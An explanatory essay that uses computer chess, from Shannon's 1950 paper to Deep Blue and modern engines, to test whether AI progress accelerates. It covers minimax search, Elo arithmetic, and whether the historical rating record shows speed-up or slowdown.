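# Does AI Progress Speed Itself Up? The 47 Years from Early Chess Programs to Deep Blue as a Test

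## The claim that AI progress speeds itself up, and why chess is cited

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computing that tries to get machines to do what people do by thinking, such as playing games, translating, answering questions and writing programs. Many people who follow the field believe the snowball claim, which is that AI progress starts slowly and accelerates because earlier gains make later gains come faster. Progress that sped up for some unrelated reason would not be enough to make the claim true.

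The usual illustration starts with chess. In March 1950 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, published a paper on how to make a computer play the game. In May 1997, 47 years later, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to this account, successes then came faster and faster, in the board game Go, answering questions and writing software.

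The 47 years run from 1950 to 1997, but other ways of counting give slightly different numbers. IEEE Spectrum's *How IBM's Deep Blue Beat World Champion Chess Player Garry Kasparov* counts "five decades" from the late 1940s. *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess*, by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the history of AI progress, measures a different period: the roughly 49 years AI took to go from beginner's play to a rating above any human's.

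Among named authors, Andy Jones, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, comes closest to this story in his five-minute talk *Horses* (2025). He says that engines took decades to overtake horses and computers took years to overtake chess masters, but Anthropic's model took six months to overtake him at answering new colleagues' technical questions. Jones counts only the time a machine took to go from clearly worse to clearly better than whoever it replaced, which is why he gives chess "years" rather than half a century. A 2023 keynote published by Silverchair, a publishing-technology company, goes further. It says that AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, mastered chess in four hours, and it predicts a period of "hyper-acceleration". Those four hours cover one training run and leave out the years of engineering that made it possible, so they shouldn't be compared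 with the 47 years from Shannon to Deep Blue.

### Two arguments inside the claim

The story combines two arguments that need different evidence. The interval argument, based on dates, is that successive AI achievements have taken less and less time. The feedback argument is that advances in AI help cause further advances. Jordan Fisher, a programmer, argues in *Why AI is accelerating, and why we have little time left* (2025) that because AI is software, people will use it to write better AI once it writes software better than they do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* applies the feedback argument to AI research, describing how systems that can do all the work of that research would build more capable systems, which would do it even better.

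Either argument could hold without the other. Intervals could shrink merely because people put in more money and effort, and Fisher himself lists investment of hundreds of billions of dollars, an influx of talented people and fierce competition among his reasons for the current speed. Early successes may have attracted some of that money, in which case progress did in a sense speed itself up, but through investors rather than through what the machines can do. Conversely, AI could help with every new step while the steps got harder at the same rate, and then the intervals would stay the same.

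Chess doesn't bear equally on the two arguments. A program that plays better chess is no better at writing chess programs. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) wrote that his machine's chief weakness was that it would not learn from its mistakes, so any improvement had to come from improving the program. He considered a program that would adjust its own settings based on the results of its games, but thought the methods known at the time were not very practical. Faster computers helped chess programmers a great deal, but programs' better play helped them little or not at all. The progress from early chess programs to Deep Blue therefore mostly shows how AI advances when people supply the improvements, and it is weak evidence for or against feedback.

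Critics make two main replies. The first is that chess programs improved at a steady rate. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* describes progress since 1951 as fairly regular, apart from a jump in 2008 worth about four years of ordinary improvement. The second is that returns diminish. According to a January 2018 post on the blog of CITP, a technology-policy centre at Princeton University, chess ratings rose in a straight line from the 1980s while computing power and the efficiency of programs both grew exponentially.

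The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Where the Falling Einstein Meets the Rising Mouse* that he used to think the data showed machines passing quickly through the human range. He shifted his view after encountering the work of Katja Grace of AI Impacts, who found that chess programs took about fifty years to go from beating the worst human players to beating the best. He called her evidence "overall very convincing".

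### Why chess

Shannon chose chess for reasons that still make it a good test case. Its rules and goal are exact, and it is neither trivial nor hopelessly hard. People generally agreed that playing it well took thinking, so if a machine did so, they would have to either admit that machines could think or narrow what they meant by the word. The hope that one success in AI would make others easier also dates from the start of computer chess. Shannon hoped that chess would act as a "wedge" into more important problems, and listed translating between languages, logical deduction and orchestrating melodies among the possible developments "in the immediate future".

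According to the encyclopedia article *Computer Chess and Search*, Shannon's paper was the basis for most early chess programs, which is the best argument for measuring from 1950. An article on the chess site ChessBase counts beating the world champion among the first "grand challenge" problems of AI, so chess gives the test a famous endpoint. Computer scientists had for decades treated chess as a "meter stick" for the field, according to a Scientific American article published twenty years after Deep Blue's win. Unlike translation or conversation, chess also has a numerical scale of strength that covers people and machines over decades.

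### How a chess program chooses a move

A chess program of Shannon's kind looks ahead by listing every legal move from the current position, then every legal reply to each move, then every answer to each reply, so the possibilities branch like a tree. Programmers measure the tree's depth in plies, where one ply is a single move by one side. The word "move" can mislead in older texts. Shannon usually meant one move by each player, so his "three moves deep" is six plies. *Computer Chess Programming as told by C.E. Shannon in the year 1950* (Hsu, 2022) retells his paper in plies.

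The program stops at the chosen depth and gives each final position a number, called its evaluation, which is positive if White is better off and negative if Black is. Shannon's sample formula adds up each side's pieces (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight, 1 for a pawn), takes off half a point for each weak pawn, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move, and then subtracts Black's total from White's. Suppose White is a knight ahead but has one more weak pawn than Black and five fewer legal moves. The evaluation is 3 − 0.5 − 0.5 = +2, about as good as two extra pawns. The king counts 200, more than everything else together, so no other gain can make up for losing it.

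The program then works backwards from those numbers, assuming that White always chooses the move that leads to the highest one and Black the move that leads to the lowest. Here is a made-up example three plies deep (White, Black, White), with two choices at each turn.

| White's first move | Black's reply | Evaluations after White's second move | Best for White |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A1 | +3 or +1 | +3 |
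| A | A2 | +2 or −4 | +2 |
| B | B1 | +9 or +5 | +9 |
| B | B2 | 0 or −1 | 0 |

After move A, Black will choose reply A2, because it holds White to +2 where A1 would allow +3. After move B, Black will choose B2, which holds White to 0. The program therefore scores A at +2 and B at 0, and plays A. Move B could lead to the highest-scoring position in the tree, the +9, but only if Black blunders. Game theorists call this procedure minimax.

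Depth matters because evaluations taken too early can be badly wrong. In an exchange of queens, White captures and is nine points ahead until Black recaptures on the next ply. A program that stopped searching before the recapture would score an even trade as the win of a queen. But a typical position has about 30 legal moves, so each further ply multiplies the work by about 30, and three plies already give 27,000 positions. Shannon estimated that six plies would require about a billion evaluations. At a millionth of a second each, which he called very optimistic, the machine would spend more than 16 minutes on every move. Searching to the end of a 40-move game would involve some 10^120 lines of play, far beyond any computer.

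Diminishing returns in chess are unsurprising, because a program that searches every possible move needs a machine 30 times as fast to search one ply deeper.

Shannon saw that searching less would avoid part of the problem. He cited an experiment by the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot, who had chess masters think aloud while studying a position. In one case, the master considered only 44 positions. Shannon therefore proposed a second type of program that would explore checks, captures and threats, ignore most quiet moves, and evaluate a position only once the captures had ended.

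### The Elo rating

To say how fast chess programs improved, one needs a measure of how well they play. The standard measure is the Elo rating, which the physicist and chess master Arpad Elo devised for human players. Only the difference between two ratings means anything. It predicts the expected score, the average number of points per game that a player should take from an opponent, counting a win as 1 and a draw as one half. If D is the player's rating minus the opponent's, then

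expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Equally rated players have D = 0, and each expects half a point per game. A lead of 100 rating points gives an expected score of 64%, a lead of 200 gives 76%, and a lead of 400 gives 91%. These percentages count a draw as half a point, so a player can score 76% while winning fewer than 76% of the games.

The formula can also be used to estimate a rating difference from results. IBM's *Deep Blue* reports that Kasparov won the first game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue won the second and sixth, and the other three were drawn. Deep Blue therefore won by 3½ points to 2½, a score of 58%, which corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points. Six games are far too few to establish a lead of that size. If Kasparov had won the last game, the same calculation would have put him 58 points ahead. AI Impacts therefore warns against reading the match as proof that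 Deep Blue had the higher rating.

Two properties of Elo ratings affect any argument about speed. First, ratings are relative to a pool of players, so a rating from games between computers does not translate exactly into a rating from human tournaments. Second, equal gains in rating multiply the ratio of two players' expected scores by equal factors. For a rating difference of D, that ratio is 10^(D/400), so it grows tenfold with every 400 points. A program that gains the same number of points each year is improving steadily on the Elo scale, but against one fixed opponent it can go from losing nearly every game to winning nearly every game within a couple of decades.

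Jones gives chess as an example of such a swing. He says that programs improved by 50 Elo points a year over forty years, and that a grandmaster who could expect to win 90% of games against a computer in 2000 would have lost 90% of them ten years later. These figures are not quite consistent. A 90% score requires a lead of about 382 points, so going from winning 90% to losing 90% requires a change of about 763 points, or fifteen years at his rate. Over ten years, the grandmaster's score would fall from roughly 81% to 19%. The correction doesn't change his point that steady progress looks sudden to whoever is being overtaken.

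### Compute, algorithmic progress and benchmarks

Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses, in training or in operation. Shannon's machine would have used all its compute in operation, starting a new search at every move. Systems that learn from examples also need compute for training. Time magazine reported in 2023 that the Perceptron Mark I of 1957, an early learning machine with 1,000 artificial neurons, took about 700,000 operations to learn to tell whether a card was marked on the left or the right.

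Algorithmic progress means improving programs or methods so that they get more performance from the same compute. Shannon's selective search is an early proposal of this kind. If a selective program played as well after looking at a million positions as an exhaustive one did after a billion, the better method would help as much as a computer a thousand times faster. A spectator sees only that the machine plays better, and can easily confuse better methods with faster hardware.

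A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to compare AI systems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, runs one made of chess positions. The positions come from games played by Stockfish, a very strong chess program, and each has a single best move. The AI system being tested submits one move for each position, and only an exact match with the answer key counts. Unlike an Elo rating, a system's score doesn't depend on which other systems take the test. But scores can't exceed 100%, so the benchmark can't measure any improvement after a system reaches that score.

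## What acceleration means and what a single interval can show

We can use a numerical scale such as the Elo rating to ask whether progress is speeding up, but progress can speed up in more than one way. The table shows four made-up quantities, measured yearly. All four start at 2 and reach 4 a year later.

| Pattern | Years 0 to 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 12 | 22 |
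| Growing steps, falling percentage rate | 2, 4, 7, 11, 16, 22 | 67 |
| Exponential growth | 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 | 2,048 |
| Super-exponential growth | 2, 4, 12, 48, 240, 1,440 | about 80 million |

A quantity that grows in equal steps doesn't accelerate. In the second row, the yearly gain rises from 2 to 6, so progress accelerates, but the gain shrinks as a share of the existing total, from 100% in the first year to 38% in the fifth. Exponential growth adds the same percentage every year (here 100%), so the doubling time stays constant. Under super-exponential growth, the percentage rises, here from 100% to 200% to 300% and so on, and each doubling takes less time than the last.

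People use "snowballing" for all of these patterns except equal steps. After ten years, the mildest snowballing quantity is about three times as large as the steady one, while the super-exponential quantity is about 39,000 times as large as the exponential one. We can therefore predict very little from the claim that AI progress accelerates unless we know which pattern is meant.

A single formula can produce all four patterns. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from Forethought, starts from a standard model in which the speed of growth depends on the level already reached. If A is the level and k a constant, then

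speed of growth = k × A^p.

When p is 0, the level makes no difference and growth is steady. When p is between 0 and 1, the steps grow but the percentage rate falls. When p is 1, growth is exponential, and when p is above 1, it is super-exponential. In this model, a p above 1 also makes A reach infinity by a definite date, though the paper's author doubts that anyone in the field expects that. Other super-exponential series, including the one in the table, stay finite at every date.

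Exponential growth can be slow. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten notes that a bank account that pays 1% a year grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. Computing power, which doubled every 18 months, grew roughly ten-billion-fold in fifty years. Felten also claimed that virtually nothing in nature or human affairs grows super-exponentially. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, disagreed in a comment under the post, citing the human population, whose growth rate rose from 0.001% a year to 0.01%, then 0.1%, then 1%. That is a good counterexample, although Christiano added that growth rates can't keep rising forever.

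### Why the start of an S-shaped curve looks exponential

Growth that runs into a ceiling follows an S-shaped curve, starting slowly, speeding up, and then slowing again. Suppose a quantity can never exceed 1,000, and the ratio of its current value to the amount remaining below 1,000 doubles each year. Here it is beside a quantity that itself doubles each year.

| Year | 0 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 12 |
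|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 2 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 512 | 2,048 | 8,192 |
| S-shaped | 2 | 8 | 31 | 60 | 114 | 339 | 672 | 891 |

For the first four years the two are practically identical, because the S-shaped quantity is still far below its ceiling. In the fifth year it grows by 94% while the other grows by 100%, a difference that a small measurement error would hide. Kevin Kenny, another commenter under Felten's post, wrote that many natural processes look exponential but are S-shaped, and that the turning point is very hard to predict until it has almost arrived.

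A run of exponential growth doesn't prove that more will follow. But "everything levels off eventually" is a weak objection to the snowball claim because it doesn't specify when. As *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues, if the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, a model of explosive growth could eventually fail and still describe an enormous rise before then.

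### One interval gives one average speed

Suppose a chess program improves from a rating of 800 to 2800 in 47 years. These round numbers are close to the real ones. AI Impacts puts a beginner at around 800 and the highest human rating on record at 2882. The program gained 2,000 points, or about 43 a year on average. We can calculate only this average from the interval. We can't tell whether the program gained 43 points every year, improved slowly for decades and then quickly, or made most of its progress early.

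These histories all take 47 years, but one more reading, taken halfway through, distinguishes them. A program that improves steadily is at 1800 after 23½ years. If the reading is 1300, the program gained 500 points in the first half and 1,500 in the second, so its average rate of improvement tripled from about 21 points a year to about 64. If the reading is 2300, it gained 1,500 points in the first half and 500 in the second, so its progress slowed.

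The midpoint test is crude. An S-shaped climb can also pass through 1800 at the halfway mark. Telling it from a steady climb takes more readings, such as at the quarter points, where the steady program would be rated 1300 and 2300. And if the midpoint rating could be off by 100 points either way, a reading of 1850 can't show whether progress was steady, sped up or slowed down.

The test also cannot show that ratings grew exponentially, because a percentage of an Elo rating has no meaning. FIDE, the international chess federation, calls the rating scale "an arbitrary one" in its regulations (FIDE, 2023), and the scale's zero is arbitrary too. Constant percentage growth from 800 to 2800 would give a rating of about 1497 halfway through the interval. Adding 1,000 points to everybody's rating would change no prediction about any game, but constant percentage growth from 1800 to 3800 would give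 a halfway rating of about 2615. That is 1615 on the original scale, more than 100 points above the first result.

The 47 years from Shannon's 1950 paper to Deep Blue also lack a starting rating, because the paper described how a program could work but didn't provide one that could be rated. AI Impacts dates the entry of chess programs into the human range to 1957 at the latest. The 47-year interval therefore measures how long a project took, and on its own it doesn't even give an average speed in rating points.

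### The same progress has different shapes on different scales

Even with many readings, whether progress appears to accelerate depends on which measure is plotted. For example, a program might start 800 rating points behind a human champion of fixed strength and gain exactly 40 points a year. In the table, "odds" means the program's expected score divided by the champion's.

| Year | Rating lead | Odds | Expected score |
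|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −800 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 10 | −400 | 0.1 | 9% |
| 15 | −200 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 20 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 25 | +200 | 3.2 | 76% |
| 30 | +400 | 10 | 91% |
| 40 | +800 | 100 | 99% |

The rating rises in a straight line. The odds grow exponentially, by about 26% a year, or tenfold every decade. The expected score follows an S-shaped curve. It gains 8 percentage points in the first decade, 41 in each of the next two, and 8 in the last, so the climb from 9% to 91% takes 20 years. This program's progress is therefore steady when measured by rating, accelerating when measured by odds, and levelling off by the last decade when measured by expected score.

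Elo ratings have this property because they are logarithms. They are closely related to the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every player a positive number called a strength and sets the odds between two players equal to the ratio of their strengths. An Elo rating is the logarithm of that strength, scaled and shifted by constants to give familiar numbers. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* therefore objects to papers that contrast "linear" progress in chess with faster progress elsewhere, because progress in chess could equally be called exponential.

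The word "steady" has the same problem. In *Horses*, Jones applies it both to engines, which got 20% better every decade, and to chess programs, which gained 50 Elo points every year. The engines' improvement is exponential, about 38-fold over his two centuries, while the chess programs' improvement is linear in Elo. Both are steady in the sense that each graph is a straight line on some scale.

### Why steady improvement can look sudden

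Most people never see the ratings and hear about progress only when a machine beats the champion. The date of that win doesn't show how fast the machine improved. Suppose the imaginary program plays the champion in a six-game match every five years, and assume for simplicity that no game ends in a draw, so it needs four wins. Its chance of winning the match is less than one in a thousand in year 10, about 3% in year 15, about 34% in year 20, and about 85% in year 25. The program gained 400 points between years 15 and 25, the same as in its first ten years, when it would have lost almost any match and nobody would have had a reason to report on it.

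The date of a computer's victory also depends on how strong the reigning champion is. Against a champion rated 200 points lower, a program would have had the same chances five years earlier.

Practical consequences can arrive just as abruptly. In Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 4*, Felten models this by supposing that a machine's error rate on some task falls exponentially while the human error rate stays constant, and that a right answer is worth more than a wrong one. If people misjudge 8% of images and the machine's error rate halves every two years, from 32% to 16%, 8%, 4% and then 2%, anyone who uses whichever is better gets 92% of the answers right for the first four years, even though the machine is improving. Two years after the machine matches people, they get 96% right, which is half of the possible improvement. On a graph covering a longer period, the rise in value looks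 like a single step.

The real step is probably less steep than that. The model leaves out cost, and a machine that makes somewhat more mistakes than a person can still be worth using if it is much cheaper. Jones says the system that took over his question-answering cost a thousandth of what he did. A commenter under Felten's post added that people and machines make different errors, so even a weaker machine can help by flagging the cases where the two disagree. Still, the basic point holds up well. Jones gives the example of horses in the United States, 90% of which disappeared between 1930 and 1950, after two centuries of gradual improvement in engines.

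### Felten and his readers on the right scale for chess

Felten also wrote the CITP post about chess ratings rising in a straight line. In it he called Elo the "natural measure" of chess skill, which is why he counted the improvement as merely linear despite the exponential growth in what went into it. (He went on to ask whether designing better machines might be like chess in this respect.)

Readers objected that a straight line in Elo represents exponential improvement in quality. One of them, commenting on the forum of the website Boing Boing under *Critical perspectives on the Singularity from eminent computer scientist Ed Felten* (2018), compared chess with rock climbing. Tens of millions of people climb, the reader wrote, but only a few thousand can manage a climb graded 5.14, and probably fewer than a hundred a 5.15. The grades look evenly spaced, but each takes far more training than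 the one before. If chess ratings work the same way, Felten's graph only looks linear.

Felten replied a few days later, in Princeton CITP's *Singularity Skepticism 3*. He defined an alternative rating, "ExpElo", which turns Elo's differences into ratios, much like the odds in the table above. The two ratings predict the same results, but a straight line in Elo becomes an exponential curve in ExpElo. He conceded that anyone can always turn linear growth into exponential growth by exponentiating the measure, or turn it back by taking logarithms. So the question is which measure best matches what people mean by skill. For chess he chose Elo, because Arpad Elo proposed it long before this argument about AI, chess officials adopted it, and the US Chess Federation sorts players into classes 200 points wide.

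He is right about the mathematics. The appeal to custom is weaker, because officials might find evenly spaced classes handy for sorting human players whatever "skill" is. A better defence of Elo is that a given difference in rating has the same meaning all along the scale. A lead of 200 points means an expected score of 76% whether the players are novices or grandmasters. Ken Regan, a chess master and computer scientist at the University at Buffalo, calls this "additive invariance" in his slides and counts 11 of these 200-point steps between an adult beginner and the world champion.

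But ratios of Bradley-Terry strength have a meaning too. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, explains that a player who doubles their strength doubles their odds against every opponent, and that a strength of zero would mean always losing. Elo is like Celsius, and strength is like Kelvin. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on the scale, but 2°C isn't twice as hot as 1°C, because the zero is a convention. "Twice as hot" makes sense on the Kelvin scale, which starts at absolute zero. The analogy is imperfect, because converting Elo to strength changes the shape of a graph, while converting Celsius to Kelvin only shifts it.

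Chess results show how often one player beats another as well as who is better. Sami Liedes, a commenter under Felten's third post, therefore went too far, at least for chess, when he dismissed the whole dispute. He argued that we only have a list of players ordered from worst to best, so any number attached to them is arbitrary and its growth rate is evidence of nothing. But the Elo formula makes predictions that can fail. If A's odds against B are 10 to 1, and B's against C are 10 to 1, then A's against C should be 100 to 1. Where such predictions hold, the ratings record more than an order, though they don't determine whether to take the logarithm.

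I don't think the readers' alternative comes out well as a measure of quality, though.

Between years 20 and 30, the imaginary program's odds rise from 1 to 10, a gain of 9, which is ten times the previous decade's gain. If odds measured quality, each decade's progress would far exceed all earlier progress combined, even though the program climbs the same two of Regan's units each time. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* gives another reason for doubt. The best engines would never lose to a human, even over thousands of games, but few people would call them infinitely better at chess. They win so reliably largely because humans eventually make a clear mistake and the engines don't. The climbing argument has a different weakness, since it measures skill by how few people reach a level. If a million beginners took up chess tomorrow, a 2000-rated program would outrank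 a larger share of players without playing any better.

Felten told Liedes that he was arguably right about chess, but that other tasks have a clear natural measure, such as the error rate in image recognition. But error rates have the same problem, because a system whose errors fall from 20% to 10% to 5% gains 10 percentage points and then only 5, which looks like slowing down, even though it halves its errors both times. The blogger srconstantin (2017), in *more on progress in image recognition*, plotted the negative logarithm of the error rate, which rises as errors fall, on six image benchmarks. The trend rose on nearly all of them and was clearly straight on some, and she compared the plots to Elo ratings in chess and Go.

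Part of Felten's reply holds on any scale, because nobody can play better than perfectly and so chess ratings have a ceiling. Felten imagined a player who errs on 1% of moves in fifty-move games, or about once every two games. He reckoned that she would play half her games flawlessly and score at least 25% against a perfect opponent, which would put her no more than about 200 points below perfection. Using Regan's research, he put perfect play at around 3600 and the best programs of the time at 3400 to 3500. At 50 points a year, growth would stop within a few years. Another commenter doubted that programs were so close to perfect and proposed counting how often an engine errs in positions with seven pieces or fewer when it can't consult the tables of perfect moves that computers have already worked out for them.

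The right scale depends on what one wants to know. Elo suits the study of how regularly programmers improved their programs, because equal gains multiply the odds by the same factor. Predicting when a champion will start losing requires the expected score against that champion, and an employer needs to know the cost of the machine and of its mistakes. Felten remarks in the CITP post that a ten-billion-fold improvement in computing hasn't made people ten billion times happier. The feedback argument depends on how much the system speeds up AI research, which neither a rating nor its exponential measures.

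Measures of practical consequences can also mislead about when AI improved. The Effective Altruism Forum essay considers economic measures the least bad, because a doubling of unemployment clearly matters, but it also points out that products and working habits can lag behind what the models can already do. A company's use of AI may therefore rise suddenly because its staff changed how they work, long after the system became good enough.

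## Chess programs from 1950 to 1997 and after

Enough chess ratings survive to check the story of the 47 years, but its start and end dates need checking first, because other dates are just as defensible.

In 1948, two years before Shannon's paper came out, Alan Turing and David Champernowne worked out a set of rules for choosing chess moves, which they called Turochamp. No computer of the time could run it. Turing tried it against a colleague, Alick Glennie, in 1952, working out its moves by hand and taking up to half an hour over each. Turochamp lost in 29 moves. Experts who rebuilt the program for a 2012 conference found that Turing had departed from its rules on the first move. In November 1951 Dietrich Prinz ran a chess program on a computer in Manchester, but it could only solve puzzles in which one side forces checkmate in two moves. In 1956 the MANIAC computer at Los Alamos beat a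 novice at a simplified form of the game. Alex Bernstein's 1957 program, which ran on an IBM 704 mainframe, was the first that could play a full game of ordinary chess.

So 1950 is the date of a plan on paper, seven years before a machine played a full game.

The end date also depends on the milestone chosen. In 1996, Deep Blue became the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a game at normal tournament speed. It lost that match to Kasparov 4–2 but won the rematch in May 1997. AI Impacts prefers to use ratings, so it ends the interval in 2006, when the program Rybka 1.2 reached 2902 and passed the highest rating any human had achieved by then, Kasparov's 2851. The table gives the interval in years for each pair of start and end dates.

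| Start | 1996, one game | 1997, the match | 2006, the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1948, Turochamp | 48 | 49 | 58 |
| 1950, Shannon's paper | 46 | 47 | 56 |
| 1957, Bernstein's program | 39 | 40 | 49 |

Chess took 40, 47 or 49 years to the 1997 match, depending on whether the count starts in 1957, 1950 or 1948. The 40-year figure covers the time from the first full game played by a machine to the defeat of the champion. AI Impacts also gives 49 years, but it counts from 1957 to 2006.

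Machines overtook people at chess gradually. Deep Thought beat a grandmaster, Bent Larsen, in a tournament in 1988. After Deep Blue's win in 1997, Kasparov's successor Vladimir Kramnik drew 4–4 with the program Deep Fritz in 2002, and Kasparov drew two matches against other programs in 2003. The last known human win against a top machine under normal tournament conditions came in November 2005, when Ruslan Ponomariov beat Fritz. A year later Kramnik, still world champion, lost 4–2 to Deep Fritz. Ponomariov's win came 17 years after Larsen's loss, and Deep Blue's win falls about halfway between them.

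### The best programs and their ratings

For the first decade there are hardly any results from which to calculate a rating, so the usual source is a chart in *ROBOT*, by the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998). He drew the rating of chess machines rising steadily from 800 in 1956, a level he labelled "infant", to over 2700 in 1997. Modern programs mostly play each other, and whoever keeps the rating list chooses the scale. Pohl (2026), for example, sets Stockfish 19 at 3905 and rates the other programs relative to it.

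In between, the figures come mostly from the US Chess Federation, which rated programs on their games against people, and from the Swedish Chess Computer Association. The Swedish testers ran thousands of games between programs on standard computers, and in 2000 they calibrated their scale with games against humans.

| Program | Year | Rating | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bernstein's program | 1957 | about 800 | Moravec's chart |
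| Mac Hack VI | 1968 | 1529 | US rating |
| Chess 4.6 | 1978 | 2040 | US rating |
| Belle | 1983 | 2363 | Performance in one tournament |
| Deep Thought | 1989 | 2551 | US rating |
| Deep Blue | 1997 | over 2700 | Moravec's chart |
| Rybka 1.2 | 2006 | 2902 | Swedish list |
| Stockfish 19 | 2026 | 3905 | Pohl's computers-only scale |

Bernstein contributed a complete program that ran on a real machine. Mac Hack, which Richard Greenblatt wrote at MIT, was an early program to use a transposition table, which stores positions the program has already evaluated. When a different order of moves leads to the same position, the program looks up the stored result instead of searching again. The Chess series, by Larry Atkin and David Slate at Northwestern University, benefited from iterative deepening. A program using this method searches one ply deep, then starts again and searches two, then three,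 using the results of each search to decide which moves to examine first in the next. Monty Newborn, who helped organise the first computer championship, recalled in remarks reprinted by ChessBase that the method raised programs from the lower end of class A (1800 to 1999) almost to master level (2200) within a year or two.

Ken Thompson's Belle introduced hardware built only for chess. Feng-hsiung Hsu and his colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University put such hardware on a custom chip for Deep Thought. At IBM they built Deep Blue, in which 480 chess processors worked in parallel and examined 200 million positions a second. Rybka later passed the human record without special hardware, on a home computer with a 1.2 GHz processor. In 2009 a program running on a mobile phone won a tournament in Buenos Aires with nine wins and a draw. Stockfish, which currently leads many rating lists, uses a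 neural network to judge positions.

The 800 rating is the least reliable of these. AI Impacts couldn't find Moravec's sources, and noted that writers commonly rate the programs of the 1950s and 1960s between 800 and 1200. Another unsourced chart, published in 2002, shows a machine rated above 1000 in about 1950, when no machine could play a whole game. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) also starts with Bernstein at novice level, but this adds little support because the paper lists Moravec's book among its sources.

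Mac Hack's rating is based on about half a dozen tournaments against humans. Greenblatt recalled that in its best one it performed like a player rated 1820, some 300 points above its official rating.

The strength of programs in the early 1980s is also uncertain, even though they often played people by then. Cray Blitz earned a US rating of 2258 in 1981. In August 1982 it joined Belle and two other leading programs in a match against four Pittsburgh players, whose ratings averaged 2035, and the players won 10–6. By the Elo formula, that result puts the average program at about 1950. A year later Belle scored 8½ out of 12 at the US Open, a performance rating of 2363. Sixteen or twelve games are too few to measure a rating accurately, which explains these differences better than programs getting 300 points worse and then 400 points better in two years.

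Deep Blue never got a proper rating because it played so few games. Kasparov demanded another match, but IBM refused and dismantled the machine.

Modern ratings, by contrast, are based on plenty of games but have no common scale. Banks (2026), in *CCRL Rating Lists and Statistics (5th September 2026)*, rates Stockfish 18 at 4093 on one list and 3829 on another, both for variants of chess that shuffle the starting position. The Computer Chess Index (2026) rates the same program at 3553, 3627 or 3665, depending on the time allowed. Pohl says engines have had no human or "realistic" Elo numbers since they became stronger than people, and he calls his own unit "Celo", for computer Elo. The 3905 in the table therefore can't be compared with Kasparov's 2851, or even with Rybka's 2902.

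### Whether the pace rose, held or fell

The next table shows the rating points gained per year. The row from Deep Thought to Deep Blue subtracts 100 points from Deep Thought's rating, because US ratings generally ran about 100 points above FIDE's, and treats Deep Blue's rating as exactly 2700. The last row covers the Swedish list through its final edition in 2023, when the top program was rated 3586.

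| Period | Points gained | Points a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1957–1968, Bernstein to Mac Hack | 729 | 66 |
| 1968–1978, to Chess 4.6 | 511 | 51 |
| 1978–1983, to Belle | 323 | 65 |
| 1983–1989, to Deep Thought | 188 | 31 |
| 1989–1997, to Deep Blue | 249 | 31 |
| 1997–2006, to Rybka | 202 | 22 |
| 2006–2023, on the Swedish list | 684 | 40 |

Belle's figure comes from a single tournament and probably overstates its strength. Without Belle, the programs gained 46 points a year from 1978 to 1989, and the four rates before Deep Blue's victory are 66, 51, 46 and 31. Progress therefore seems to have slowed rather than sped itself up.

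The midpoint test gives a milder result. Halfway between 1957 and 1997 is 1977, and steady progress from 800 to 2700 would have reached 1750 by then. Chess 4.5 was rated 1722 in July 1976 and Chess 4.6 was rated 2040 in April 1978, so the best program in mid-1977 was rated around 1900, or 1800 on FIDE's scale. The first twenty years brought 1,000 or 1,100 points, and the second twenty brought 800 or 900. If the pace had tripled in the second half, as in the imaginary case with a slow start, the best program of 1977 would have been rated about 1275 and would have struggled against club players, but the actual best program won the Minnesota Open that February with five wins and a loss.

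That test depends on the rating of 800 for Bernstein's program, though. If the program actually played at 1200, the gain was only 600 or 700 points in the first half and larger in the second, so the pace would have risen by up to 50%.

Jonathan Schaeffer, a computer scientist who wrote one of the leading chess programs of the 1980s, says in a piece for ChessBase that progress was slow in the 1950s and 1960s but did accelerate from 1970, when programmers began meeting every year at tournaments. He may be right about the 1950s and 1960s. The gain of 66 points a year from Bernstein to Mac Hack is an average over eleven years for which there are almost no ratings, and Schaeffer treats Mac Hack as a breakthrough, "a huge increase in performance". A decade of little progress followed by one big jump would fit both his account and the table.

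Starting from Mac Hack, the first program with a rating earned against people, avoids the guesswork. Deep Blue's 2700 is equivalent to 2800 on the US scale. Steady progress from Mac Hack's 1529 at the end of 1968 to 2800 in May 1997 would give a rating of 2165 in early 1983. The three ratings from around then, 2258, 1950 and 2363, average 2190, which fits a steady pace well.

Results against people offer another rough check, one that doesn't require a rating list. In the Harvard Cup, a series of events between American grandmasters and computers, the machines scored 2½ out of 16 in 1989 and 12½ out of 36 in 1995. By the Elo formula, the average machine went from about 290 points behind its opponents to 110 behind, a gain of 30 points a year. The close match with the table's 31 is partly luck, because the entrants changed and sixteen games is a small sample, but these results show no sign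 that progress sped up as the machines approached the top.

The slowest row in the table, 22 points a year from Deep Blue to Rybka, is misleading because it compares a one-off supercomputer with a program on a home PC. The top rating on the Swedish list, which tested commercial programs on ordinary computers throughout, rose from 2418 to 2902 over the same nine years, or 54 points a year. Nobody kept building bigger versions of Deep Blue after 1997, so programs on home computers were still catching up with its 1997 strength during those years.

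The Swedish list is the best record available for the later decades. From 1984 to 2018, the top program's rating rose from 1631 to 3502, or 55 points a year. At a steady pace it would have reached 2567 in 2001, but it was already 2709. The top rating therefore rose by 63 points a year in the first half of the period and 47 in the second, a modest slowdown.

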